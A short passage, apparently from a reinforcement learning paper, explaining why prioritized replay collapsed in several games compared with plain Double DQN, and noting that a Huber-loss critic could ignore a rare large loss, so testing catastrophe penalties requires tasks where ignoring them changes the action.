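Prioritized replay collapsed in four games, and the equivalence explains why. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the learned value of a reward that averages 1 has a fixed point of about -0.04, so scoring appears to have no value. Plain Double DQN with uniform replay performed well. It clearly beat SAMPLE in Freeway, and the five runs per game showed no reliable difference in the other four games. For rare losses like these, the simplest remedy is to turn prioritization off.

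The experiment can detect critics that overreact to rare losses but not critics that ignore them. A critic trained with a Huber loss with c = 1 would estimate the value of the same reward at about 1.59, almost ignoring the loss of 30, and the agent could still score well because the normal games have no such loss. Testing whether a critic has learned a catastrophe penalty requires a task in which ignoring the penalty leads to the wrong action, as in the two-action example.
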